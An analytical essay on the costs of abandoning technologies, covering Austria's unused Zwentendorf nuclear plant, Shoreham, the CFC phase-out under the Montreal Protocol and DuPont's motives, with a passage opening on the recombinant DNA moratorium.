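Verbund, the federal electricity company, and seven of Austria's nine provincial utilities founded a joint company, GKT, in February 1970 to build a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube northwest of Vienna. Construction began in April 1972. The owners had ordered a boiling water reactor with a net output of 692 megawatts from the German manufacturer Kraftwerk Union, and they planned to start it in September 1976. Sanda (2024), in *Die Notwendigkeit eines Wirtschaftsarchives für die Forschung über die Gemeinschaftskernkraftwerk Tullnerfeld*, a thesis based on GKT's archive, reports that the builders finished the plant in 1976. Engineers then tested it for two years with steam from non-nuclear sources.

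Political support had weakened in the meantime. The conservative People's Party was in government when Austria chose nuclear power in the late 1960s but withdrew its support for Zwentendorf in 1977, according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. The hardest question was where to put the radioactive waste. Villages near the proposed sites refused it, and Meadows (1987) reports that Hungary, Egypt and China did too. The Shah of Iran was willing to take it but then fell from power.

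Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, wanted a broad majority in parliament before the plant started, but the People's Party would not give him one. In January 1978 he had rejected a referendum, saying that even experts disagreed about nuclear power, but in June his party proposed one. Kreisky then linked the result to his own future as chancellor, according to Hubauer's *Das Atomkraftwerk Zwentendorf*, a history based on Austrian radio broadcasts. That gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. The electricity industry spent 35 million schillings on its campaign.

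On 5 November 1978, 1,606,308 people voted against starting the plant and 1,576,839 voted for it. The no vote was 50.47 per cent on a turnout of 64.1 per cent. The result would have been reversed if 15,000 no voters had voted yes instead. Lower Austria, the province where the plant stands, voted narrowly in favour, but the surrounding district of Tulln voted about 62 per cent against.

In December parliament banned the use of nuclear fission for Austria's energy supply. The ban was an ordinary law, and for several years the plant's owners hoped a later parliament would repeal it. Parliament made the ban part of the constitution in 1999.

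### Why the published costs differ

Published figures for the cost of Zwentendorf range from 5.2 to 14 billion schillings, mainly because they refer to different dates. The lowest is an estimate from before construction, consistent with the bids of about 4.5 to 5.1 billion in GKT's archive. Meadows gives the cost at completion as 8 billion. In September 1978, supporters of the plant spoke of "7 or 8" billion already spent, though their opponents disputed this.

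The highest figure, 14 billion schillings, causes the most confusion. Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* and Nuclear Heritage Network's *Zwentendorf NPP* both present it as the cost of building the plant, but Hubauer describes it as the total accrued by March 1985, more than six years after the vote. Hubauer's reading is better because it fits the figure of 8 billion at completion, and because the plant's present owner, the Lower Austrian energy company EVN, also estimates about €1 billion for construction and upkeep together. At the fixed rate of 13.76 schillings to the euro, 14 billion schillings is €1.02 billion.

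That conversion ignores inflation, so the table below converts each figure at the fixed rate and then multiplies it by the approximate rise in Austrian consumer prices up to 2025, which is 5.8-fold from 1971, 3.6-fold from 1978 and 2.6-fold from 1985.

| Figure (schillings) | What it covers | Price year | Euros at the fixed rate | Euros at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 billion | Estimate before construction | 1971 | 0.38 billion | 2.2 billion |
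| 8 billion | Construction, at completion | 1978 | 0.58 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 14 billion | Construction and later costs, probably including interest | 1985 | 1.02 billion | 2.6 billion |

The first two figures are almost the same at 2025 prices, so general inflation could explain most of the apparent overrun. The comparison is rough because the owners spent the 8 billion schillings over several years, when each schilling was worth more than in 1978. The true figure is probably somewhat above €2.1 billion.

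The extra 6 billion between 1978 and 1985 is harder to break down. Interest alone could explain nearly all of it, since 8 billion schillings at 9 per cent a year would have grown to almost 14 billion by March 1985, but some of it must be wages and upkeep. GKT's accounts listed the first load of fuel with the plant and the uranium for later loads separately, so the construction figure may include the first load but probably not the rest.

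The cost of the reversal should include upkeep, which was new spending on a plant that produced nothing, but not interest on the original 8 billion, which the owners would have owed on their loans whether or not the plant ran.

### The ledger for Zwentendorf

| Entry | Zwentendorf |
|---|---|
| Replacement | Not measured: the cost of other electricity, less what Zwentendorf would have spent on fuel, staff, waste and eventual dismantling |
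| Write-offs and compensation | Upkeep, of unknown amount, less about 0.84 billion schillings from sales; the 8 billion for construction stands beside the total |
| Delay | No separate estimate |
| External harm | Not measured: air pollution and carbon dioxide from coal burned instead |
| Harm avoided | Not measured: the risk of an accident |
| Who pays | The owners, most of them public companies, and through them taxpayers and electricity customers; people living near coal plants |

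Austria's largest loss was probably the cost of replacing the electricity Zwentendorf would have produced. In 1976 the head of Verbund warned that Austria would have to ration electricity if the plant did not start by the end of 1977. It never started, and Meadows notes that there were no brownouts. The lack of brownouts shows that Austria could find enough electricity without the plant, but it doesn't show how much Austria paid for that electricity.

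A coal-fired station at Dürnrohr, a short distance away, partly replaced Zwentendorf. It used the grid connection built for the nuclear plant, and most of GKT's staff moved there after retraining, which both lowered the cost of the change. Dürnrohr's construction cost would still be a poor measure of what the vote cost, because the utilities expected demand to grow by 6 or 7 per cent a year and might have built a coal station anyway.

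Running at 80 per cent of capacity, Zwentendorf would have produced about 4.8 terawatt-hours a year. If replacement electricity cost a tenth of a schilling more per kilowatt-hour than running the finished plant, the difference would be about 480 million schillings a year. Over the 20-year working life that the planners first assumed, its present value at a discount rate of 3 per cent is a little over 7 billion schillings, nearly as much as the plant cost to build. The tenth of a schilling is an invented figure, and the true difference may have been several times larger or close to zero.

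Zwentendorf might also have run badly. Some of the four German plants of the same design had long outages, so 80 per cent may be too high. Meadows wrote in 1987 that mechanical problems had permanently closed two of them, but that was wrong, since all four were among the eight reactors that Germany closed for good in 2011.

The health effects are just as uncertain, and the German estimates of deaths from coal smoke do not apply to plants elsewhere.

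Austria also avoided some costs by never starting Zwentendorf, but only the cost of radioactive waste has a usable estimate. In 1977 Austrian planners estimated that a repository would cost 1.64 billion schillings to build, 300 million to find a site for and 61 million a year to operate for the first 45 years, or about 4.7 billion in total before discounting. They expected monitoring to cost a further 300 million a year from 2040. The repository was meant to serve three nuclear plants with a combined output of 3,300 megawatts. Zwentendorf's share of the 4.7 billion, based on capacity, would have been about 1 billion. If it had remained the only plant, it would have had to cover most of the fixed cost alone.

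### Upkeep, sales and later uses

After the referendum, the owners considered liquidation, bankruptcy and preservation. In early 1980 their committee recommended keeping the plant ready for nuclear operation until mid-1983, because the world energy market was so uncertain that Austria might need it. Workers sealed the buildings and blew hot, dry air through the pipes. Every two weeks they turned the turbine for a few hours.

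Paying to preserve the plant was reasonable while parliament might still repeal the ban. A petition to start the plant collected 421,282 signatures in 1980, against 147,016 for a rival petition, and opinion polls remained about evenly split. As late as 1985, GKT signed a preliminary agreement with a Soviet company to take its used fuel for $30 million. But the owners ended full preservation at the end of 1984 and decided on a "silent liquidation" the following March. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, support for opening the plant fell to about 10 per cent.

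The owners then tried to sell what they could. They had judged that only 26 per cent of the investment could be transferred to another site, since the plant's designers had fitted it to Zwentendorf. Even that was far too optimistic. Sanda reproduces the company's account of its sales up to December 1994, in millions of schillings:

| Item sold | Proceeds | Cost of selling | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
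| Uranium for later fuel loads | 800.6 | 25.0 | 775.6 |
| First fuel load | 176.3 | 160.4 | 15.9 |
| Plant components | 97.7 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Total | 1,074.6 | 239.2 | 835.4 |

The original gives the net total as 853.7 million, but its rows add up to a different figure, probably because two digits were swapped. Over 90 per cent of the net proceeds came from uranium that had never been made into fuel for the plant. The components brought in 44 million after costs, about 0.5 per cent of what the plant had cost. Specialised equipment has few buyers, and the likely ones in this case were German plants of the same design. Ordinary equipment sold little better. In 1996 GKT offered its industrial washing machines to a football club at a tenth of the price of new ones, but the sale fell through.

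Converting the plant to burn gas would have kept more of it in use. The owners approved the idea in December 1990, at an expected cost of 6 billion schillings, but the project failed. Provincial politicians objected that the area had enough power stations and that an existing gas plant at Theiss needed only a flue gas filter.

EVN, which already held a minority stake through its predecessor, had bought out the other owners by 2005, paying the provincial companies little more than a symbolic amount. Nuclear workers from other countries train at Zwentendorf because they can enter areas that radiation would close off in a working plant. EVN also rents it out for films and events, and more than ten thousand people a year take its guided tours. In 2009 it installed €1.2 million worth of solar panels, which were expected to generate 180,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The reactor would have generated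 that much in about 16 minutes at full power. These uses have some value, but they replace almost none of the electricity the plant was built to produce. The site may be worth more to EVN than any of them, since it has cooling water, a grid connection and permission for a power station.

### What stopping before the first start-up saves

By the time Austrians voted against starting Zwentendorf, its owners had paid for nearly everything and received nothing in return, so stopping could not save the cost of construction. The referendum also led the utilities to drop plans for a second plant at St. Pantaleon ten days later. They had not begun to build it, so they lost little more than what they had spent on planning.

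Austria abandoned Zwentendorf before the reactor first ran, so the plant was never contaminated. Once a reactor starts, fission produces highly radioactive waste inside the fuel, and neutrons make the surrounding steel radioactive. In a boiling water reactor like Zwentendorf's, steam from the core also carries contamination straight to the turbine. Hubauer points out that even a test run would have ruled out simple mothballing. The fuel stayed in dry storage and never went into the reactor, though Meadows describes the plant as loaded with fuel. The owners could therefore sell the fuel as fresh uranium and dismantle or reuse the buildings like those of any other factory.

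The saving is hard to quantify because nobody has published an estimate of what it would have cost to dismantle Zwentendorf after operation. The whole amount shouldn't be counted as a gain anyway, because a plant that runs for decades earns money towards its own dismantling. On cost alone, the worst time to close a plant is just after it starts, when it is already contaminated but has earned almost no income.

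### Shoreham and who pays

The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, closed at almost exactly that point. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a private utility, built it between 1973 and 1984 for about $6 billion, six times the value Meadows put on Zwentendorf in 1987. In 1983 Suffolk County decided it could not safely evacuate people living near the plant, and the state government refused to approve an evacuation plan. LILCO ran the reactor only for tests at up to 5 per cent of full power and agreed in 1989 to give it up.

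Those tests were enough to make Shoreham a nuclear clean-up job. Decommissioning took until 1994 and cost somewhat under $200 million, a minor expense compared with the $6 billion spent on construction. The fuel had hardly been used, but the plant's new public owner had to pay another utility to take it. GKT, by contrast, sold its first load of fuel for enough to cover the cost of dismantling and selling it, though for less than the company had paid.

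Shoreham was an exception to Meadows's argument that the financial consequences of cancelling an American plant "fall on private investors rather than the public budget". Under the settlement that closed the plant, the state, which regulated LILCO's prices, let the company recover most of the cost through higher electricity bills. LILCO had a monopoly in its area, so customers could not switch suppliers and had to pay for a plant that had never supplied them with power. When a public authority took over LILCO in 1998, it also took on the remaining debt, and its customers kept paying.

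GKT's owners bore the loss first, in proportion to their shares. Verbund, which the republic owned outright, carried half, and the provincial utility in Vorarlberg carried less than 2 per cent. The utilities of Vienna and Burgenland had no stake, although people there had also voted on the plant. Lower Austria's utility wrote off its share and cut its capital from 800 to 650 million schillings, partly to absorb the loss. It is unknown how much of the total the utilities later recovered through electricity prices, or how much their public owners lost in dividends.

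Under GKT's turnkey contract with its supplier, ownership and risk were to pass to the owners only after a successful trial run. If the reactor had failed the trial, the manufacturer could have borne much of the loss, but the law prevented the trial. The handover went ahead after a delay, during which some equipment deteriorated in unheated rooms, and from then on GKT's owners had to put in more money to preserve the plant.

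## How costly was it to replace CFCs?

Most users of CFCs could usually keep a machine until it wore out and then buy one that ran on something else, whereas the 1978 referendum left Zwentendorf's owners with equipment that almost nobody else wanted. Official forecasts of the cost to the United States ranged from roughly $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year, while a critical study estimated as much as $10 billion. Later tests suggest that the official forecasts were about right. But the cost varied widely between uses, and some of it came decades later.

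### What CFCs did, and what could do it instead

General Motors' laboratories discovered CFCs in the 1920s, and the chemical company DuPont sold them under the name Freon. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), CFCs succeeded as refrigerants because they were fairly cheap to make and, unlike early alternatives, not toxic. By the mid-1970s manufacturers also used them in spray cans, plastic foam and electronics. DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

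Hydrocarbons such as butane can replace CFCs as the gas that pushes out a spray can's contents. According to the National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992), hydrocarbons cost $0.65 a kilogram, compared with $2.25 for CFCs. But hydrocarbons are flammable, so a factory had to spend about $100,000 on each production line to handle them safely.

Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. They could wash the boards with water-based solutions instead, or change the manufacturing process so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. Foam makers used CFCs to blow bubbles in plastic. Several other gases could replace them in cushions and packaging, but in insulation the gas stays in the bubbles and slows the flow of heat, so a poor choice of gas makes the foam insulate less well.

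Refrigeration was the hardest use to change. A refrigerant absorbs heat as it evaporates inside the cold space, and a compressor then turns it back into a liquid outside, where it releases the heat. Engineers design the compressor, its oil and its seals for one refrigerant. To convert an old car air conditioner to HFC-134a, the main substitute, a mechanic had to replace the hoses, seals and other parts and flush out all the old refrigerant and oil. *The High Cost of Cool* (Lieberman 1994) put the average price of that conversion at $433.

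HFC-134a is one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone. Another group of substitutes, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), contain some chlorine but do much less damage than CFCs. HCFCs were easier to introduce quickly, and governments treated them as a temporary measure.

### From the ozone warning to the ban

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that CFCs would thin the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

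Consumers and companies acted on aerosols before the US government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large brands followed. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost every American company had switched by the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans. The rest of Europe kept using CFCs in spray cans, although the European sprays sold in the United States no longer contained them.

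In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its rules to other uses of CFCs, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted that the ozone layer would lose 16 per cent. By 1983 the academy had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules.

British scientists revived the issue in May 1985, when they reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and its cause was not yet proven. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze CFC use at 1986 levels from 1989, cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998, and freeze the use of halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

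Governments tightened the agreement several times as the evidence grew stronger. Within weeks of the signing, researchers flying over Antarctica found chlorine compounds where ozone was disappearing. In March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. In 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000 and, according to the White House, in developing countries by 2010.

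The United States brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995 after scientists at a NASA press conference in February 1992 predicted severe ozone loss over North America that winter. Lieberman notes that NASA withdrew the prediction a few months later but that the new deadline stayed. The other industrial countries adopted it. *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Hammitt 2009) reports that US and European production had ended by 1996, with minor exemptions.

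### What the forecasts counted

EPA published a first analysis with its proposed rules in December 1987, concluding that the benefits far outweighed the costs, and revised the figures after receiving 497 comments. The final version, EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), estimated that a programme like the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion through 2075, in 1985 dollars and at a discount rate of 2 per cent. This is equivalent to a constant cost of about half a billion dollars a year. The estimate assumes that companies adopt new methods quickly. With slower adoption and stricter or milder rules, the total ranged from $7 billion to $65 billion.

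The EPA estimate includes materials, labour, energy, equipment, research and retraining. It omits temporary layoffs, administration and any unknown hazards of the replacement chemicals. It also covers only halving CFC use, but two years later governments decided to end CFC use entirely.

EPA also deliberately left out a large transfer of money from CFC buyers to sellers. A limit on production makes CFCs scarce, so buyers pay more than the chemicals cost to make, and sellers keep the difference. Like the compensation to Germany's reactor owners, this only moves money from one group to another. EPA expected these transfers to reach $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000. In one set of simulations, the social cost over the same years was $1.1 billion to $2.9 billion. CFC users' bills could therefore rise by much more than the cost to society.

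The National Academies estimated the cost of a full phase-out at $2.0 billion a year for the United States and $6.3 billion for the world, in 1990 dollars. They assumed that HCFCs would cost twice as much as CFCs, and HFCs three times as much. They left out halons, taxes and the cost of scrapping equipment early.

Figures for individual products show that the price of the chemical was a small part of the cost of replacing CFCs. A refrigerator contained about one kilogram of CFCs, worth $2.25. A substitute at three times the price would add at most $4.50 to the cost of making it. But the National Academies expected each new refrigerator to cost $60 more, because manufacturers would have to change the machine. For a car air conditioner, they assumed an extra $50.

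Lieberman's estimate, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is much higher. He put the cost to the United States at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion from 1994 to 2003, for refrigeration and air conditioning alone. His two largest items are cars and electricity. For cars, he assumed that 140 million existing vehicles would need two more repairs or refills, each costing $100 to $150 more than before, for a total of $28 billion to $42 billion. For electricity, he allowed between nothing and $32.1 billion in case the new refrigerants made cooling less efficient.

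| Forecast | Amount | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA (1988) | $21 billion through 2075, discounted | United States, CFCs halved and halons frozen | Full phase-out, transfers, layoffs, administration |
| National Academies (1992) | $2.0 billion a year | United States, full CFC phase-out | Halons, taxes, early scrapping |
| Lieberman (1994) | $4.5 billion to $9.9 billion a year for ten years | United States, refrigeration and air conditioning | Foams, aerosols, solvents, industrial refrigeration |

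Without existing cars and electricity, Lieberman's total falls to between $16.5 billion and $25.3 billion, or about $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion a year. That is close to the National Academies' estimate, although the two cover slightly different uses. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the costs of existing cars and electricity.

Both are doubtful. A car needed up to three pounds of refrigerant, and Lieberman reports that the retail price had risen to about $20 a pound, partly because of a new federal tax. A large part of the extra $100 to $150 per visit therefore went to the Treasury or to owners of scarce CFCs, which EPA would have counted as a transfer. The rest was a real cost, such as the extra half hour mechanics now spent capturing old refrigerant.

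On electricity, Lieberman acknowledges that recent studies by EPA, the Department of Energy and industry had found little or no loss of efficiency. He objects that they compared new machines with old ones, and that a new CFC machine would have been even more efficient. His objection is fair, but he had no measurement of the difference in efficiency, and his upper figure is the middle of a hypothetical range taken from another source.

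### How the forecasts turned out

Most forecasts of the price of substitutes were too low, at least at first. In 1987 experts assembled by EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. By 1994 HFC-134a was selling for at least $7 a pound, against less than $1 for CFCs before the controls. This price ratio was more than twice the one the National Academies had assumed. Even at seven times the old price, the refrigerant for a new refrigerator would have cost only about $13.50 more.

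The cost of the cuts themselves is harder to observe. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, estimated it from market prices. When a government limits supply, the price rises until enough buyers do without. The price increase is therefore roughly what it cost the last of those buyers to switch. This marginal cost is normally higher than the average cost, because users with easy alternatives switch first.

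Hammitt compared these prices with forecasts made in May 1986 and August 1988. The 1986 forecasts were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were used mainly in cooling, foam and aerosols, and slightly too low for CFC-113. The 1988 forecasts appear to have been too low. In his 2009 article, he judges that overall US compliance costs were comparable to what EPA had expected.

The result for CFC-113 is surprising, since electronics companies gave it up without waiting for a new chemical. The explanation may be that forecasters in 1986 already assumed cleaning would be cheap to change, or that the last companies to switch found it much harder than the first did.

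The World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* gives a more favourable account, using ten case studies to explain why many phase-outs went well. It reports that many US industries gave up CFCs "more quickly, at lower costs, or with greater environmental benefits than expected". The "or" means that some of these industries may have done better than expected on speed but not on cost, and because the cases were chosen to explain success, they cannot show how common it was. A DuPont author was less optimistic in *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout*, which concentrates on cooling, and expected tens of billions of dollars in costs still to come.

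Regulators tend to overestimate costs, but not always. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, examined 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and found that the forecast of total cost was too high for 12 and too low for 6. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, warn that early reviews like this one rest on small, overlapping samples and rough measures of actual cost. Their own review of 13 EPA rules found that in nearly 70 per cent of cases, companies had complied in substantially different ways from those the EPA expected. Electronics companies likewise moved away from CFC-113 in unexpected ways.

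This uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion that the switch was worth making. EPA valued the benefits to the United States of a programme like the Montreal Protocol at about $3.6 trillion through 2075, nearly all from avoided skin cancer deaths. It assumed that CFC use would otherwise have grown until 2050, and it valued each life at $3 million. Raising the discount rate from 2 to 6 per cent reduced the benefits sharply, but avoided cancer deaths alone were still worth about twelve times the cost. Lieberman later argued in *Doomsday Déjà vu* that the threat had been far less serious than people believed. But even his highest cost estimate for the first decade would exceed the benefits only if EPA had overstated them more than thirtyfold.

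### Why did DuPont support a ban?

DuPont spent the decade after 1974 opposing most controls. A spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. The company also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits, and in March 1988 it said it would give up CFCs entirely.

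Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the change largely to DuPont's commercial interests. The collapse of the aerosol market in the 1970s had left American producers with more capacity than they needed, and the price of CFCs did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. By the mid-1980s, DuPont earned little from CFC-11 and CFC-12. The substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them.

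DuPont could not create a market for CFC substitutes by itself. Its scientists had found several possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were either too toxic or too expensive. The company then withdrew funding for the research because customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained on sale. Only a legal limit on CFCs could change that. With a limit in place, the higher price was unlikely to provoke much resistance, since the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner.

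The threat of domestic law made an international treaty more attractive to US producers, because a treaty would bind their foreign competitors as well. In 1986 EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. US producers had already lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the domestic aerosol ban, while European companies went on selling.

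Patents probably influenced DuPont's turn against CFCs, but its patents on the substitutes are a more plausible motive than the popular explanation, that its CFC patents were running out. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that the expiry of the CFC patents had no influence, and Lieberman wrote in 1994 that they had "long since expired". Harrington and colleagues mention that DuPont held several patents on substitutes, and that it may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share.

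DuPont said it followed the science. Its representative Dwight Bedsole told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the 1988 decision. The timing partly supports him. DuPont's atmospheric scientist Mac McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel. He and Steed recommended a phase-out as soon as the panel's report appeared, and senior managers agreed within a week.

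Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont made the important decision in 1986, when the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute, and had already committed itself to substitutes by 1988. But science also influenced the 1986 decision, because Steed and McFarland had just calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. The commercial motive best explains why DuPont preferred a treaty to domestic law, but CFCs had been unprofitable for years before 1986, so the scientific findings better explain why it acted then and again in 1988.

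DuPont also gained less than it had hoped. It expected electronics companies to wait for a new solvent to replace CFC-113, the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business, but they switched to water-based cleaning. An environmental manager at one of them told the researchers that "the writing was on the wall", so his company preferred to move at its own pace. Congress also taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, which DuPont had planned to use to meet as much as 40 per cent of future demand.

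According to Andersen and colleagues, by 2017 fluorinated substitutes like those DuPont sold had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals in only about 15 per cent of their former uses. In the other 85 per cent, users had switched to a different technology, contained the chemical better or given up the product. Andersen and his co-authors took part in the phase-out and are proud of it, but their claim that other technologies replaced a large share is consistent with what happened in aerosols and electronics.

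### What kept the cost down

The Montreal Protocol limited the production and consumption of CFCs, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. An American who owned a refrigerator in 1996 could therefore keep running it, and refill it with recycled or stockpiled CFCs if it leaked. Cooling equipment lasts 10 to 25 years, so many owners could wait until a machine was due for replacement anyway. The US later set a deadline of 1995, which shortened that wait. This is the strongest part of Lieberman's complaint. He argued that manufacturers were selling equipment they had not had time to test properly.

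Scheduled cuts also let countries start with the uses that were easiest to replace. Each country had to reduce its CFC total, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, but could choose which uses to cut. The European Community made some of its early cuts cheaply in aerosols. The United States had already made most of the available aerosol cuts in the 1970s, which may be one reason why CFC prices were higher there. The Protocol measured every country's cuts from 1986 levels, so the United States got no credit for those earlier reductions.

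In the United States, EPA issued permits to producers and importers and let them trade the permits. It estimated that separate rules for every use would have needed 32 staff and cost companies $300 million a year in paperwork. The permit system needed 4 staff and cost companies $2.4 million. EPA gave the permits away according to past market shares, so the scarcity profits went to the producers until Congress taxed those profits.

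Expert panels told governments how fast they could phase out CFCs. In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set up four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) combined their findings for the negotiators who were to recommend changes to the Montreal Protocol. Tolba let engineers from companies and armed forces join the technology panel, especially from organisations that had pledged to give up CFCs. These engineers knew which substitutes worked, and their employers had less reason to exaggerate the difficulty of replacing CFCs.

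Governments could exempt essential uses from the ban where no substitute was ready. Medical inhalers were the best-known example. The exemptions kept the final and most expensive cuts from delaying all the others.

Recycling made the remaining supply of CFCs last longer. The experts EPA consulted in 1987 thought that capturing and reusing refrigerants would be cheaper than the new chemicals and quicker to introduce. But Lieberman reports that many mechanics at first ignored the requirement to recover refrigerant, particularly when servicing small machines.

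Developing countries had used few CFCs so far, but their demand was growing fast. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had ten more years to comply. From 1990, industrial countries also paid into a Multilateral Fund, whose executive committee has equal numbers of members from developing and other countries. The fund pays the agreed incremental cost of a switch, so if a factory spends $3 million on new equipment and then saves $1 million on materials, the fund pays the $2 million difference, however much the protected ozone is worth. Some factories switched faster than required because the replacement saved them money. Mexico's aerosol industry led its own transition because the alternatives were much cheaper.

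Multinational electronics firms also let others use patented cleaning methods for free and sometimes paid for their suppliers in developing countries to switch. They had a commercial reason to help, because they had promised products made without CFCs and so needed parts made without them.

### The later bills

Many asthma inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug. In the United States, those containing albuterol, a common asthma drug, were exempt from the phase-out until the end of 2008. The HFC inhalers that replaced them were patented, so cheap generic versions disappeared and patients had to pay considerably more. The change saved only a tiny amount of CFCs, so it was probably among the most expensive cuts per kilogram.

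Smuggling and illegal production added another cost. A black market in CFCs was already developing in the United States in 1994, and Hammitt says that illegal imports exposed weaknesses in monitoring. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported a more serious breach. Emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although reported production was close to zero. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had been using illegally produced CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Some of the extra CFC-11 is still in building insulation, and the gas that has escaped will remain in the atmosphere for decades.

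The largest later cost is that of changing refrigerants a second time, and in some cases a third. In 1992 governments agreed to phase out HCFCs, which had just come into use as substitutes, and industrial countries must end production by 2030. HFCs do almost no harm to ozone, but they warm the climate, and a kilogram of HFC-134a warms it far more than a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Governments agreed to reduce HFCs as well in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The risk was foreseeable in general terms, since EPA had listed unknown hazards from the replacement chemicals among the costs it could not estimate.

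This does not make the original switch a mistake, even for the climate, because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases and industry replaced most of them with something other than HFCs. The only cost to add is that of changing equipment again, and part of that cost comes from climate policy rather than from protecting the ozone layer.

| Entry | CFCs, mainly in the United States |
|---|---|
| Replacement | About $2 billion a year in the National Academies' forecast; later tests suggest that official forecasts were about the right size |
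| Write-offs and compensation | Equipment that owners scrapped or converted early, partly covered by Lieberman's estimate; scarcity profits and taxes stand beside the total |
| Delay | No separate estimate |
| External harm | Warming from HCFCs and HFCs, though less than CFCs would have caused |
| Harm avoided | About −$3.6 trillion through 2075 in EPA's forecast |
| Who pays | Buyers of cooling equipment, car owners and asthma patients; taxpayers of industrial countries, through the Multilateral Fund; small producers that could not make the substitutes |

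### Would a faster switch from HFCs be cheaper?

The Kigali Amendment gives developing countries later deadlines, as the original Protocol did. Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* that this extra time now raises the cost for almost everyone except the makers of fluorocarbons. Each air conditioner sold with an obsolete refrigerant will need that refrigerant for servicing for years, so delay adds to the number of machines that depend on it, just as delay adds houses behind a dike on the Waal. They also expect a faster phasedown to bring lower electricity bills, cleaner air near power stations and smaller payments by the countries that support the Multilateral Fund.

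Their best evidence comes from room air conditioners in China, where the refrigerant R-32 has largely replaced the older R-410A far ahead of the legal timetable because manufacturers found it cost-effective. R-32 works more efficiently than R-410A in hot weather, and it costs less to make than the patented blends that the fluorocarbon industry now promotes.

If manufacturers are switching early to save money, however, a stricter deadline would change little in that market. The gains would have to come from countries where machines with the old refrigerant still sell. Lieberman's 1994 objection also applies to the electricity savings. New air conditioners use less power partly because of improvements unrelated to the refrigerant, which governments could require without changing the HFC timetable. R-32 is itself an HFC, so its users may eventually have to switch again. The paper is a working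 draft by people who favour faster cuts, several of whom have worked on the Protocol for decades.

Lieberman thought the CFC phase-out was expensive because it was rushed, while Andersen and colleagues expect delay to make the HFC phase-down expensive. Both can be right, because the cost depends on what equipment buyers can get when the deadline arrives. In 1994 American manufacturers were still learning to build reliable equipment for HFC-134a. By 2025 Chinese factories were producing air conditioners with R-32 in large numbers, so waiting longer there would mostly add to the stock of old machines.

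## How much did the recombinant DNA moratorium and rules slow research?

The moratorium and safety rules on recombinant DNA probably set research back by two or three years at most. That estimate comes from someone who served on the committee overseeing the rules, and nobody seems to have measured the delay directly. Unlike owners of CFC equipment, who had years to switch, biologists stopped at once, but they paused only some experiments and only for seven months. Most of the delay probably came later, from rules that stayed strict after the evidence began to favour relaxing them.

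### Cutting and joining DNA

Scientists join DNA from different organisms using restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, and any two pieces of DNA cut by the same one of these enzymes will join at those ends. A biologist can cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA from a bacterium, insert a frog gene and put the ring back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene whenever it divides. If it can also read the gene, it makes the protein that the gene encodes. Bacteria might produce medicines such as insulin this way.

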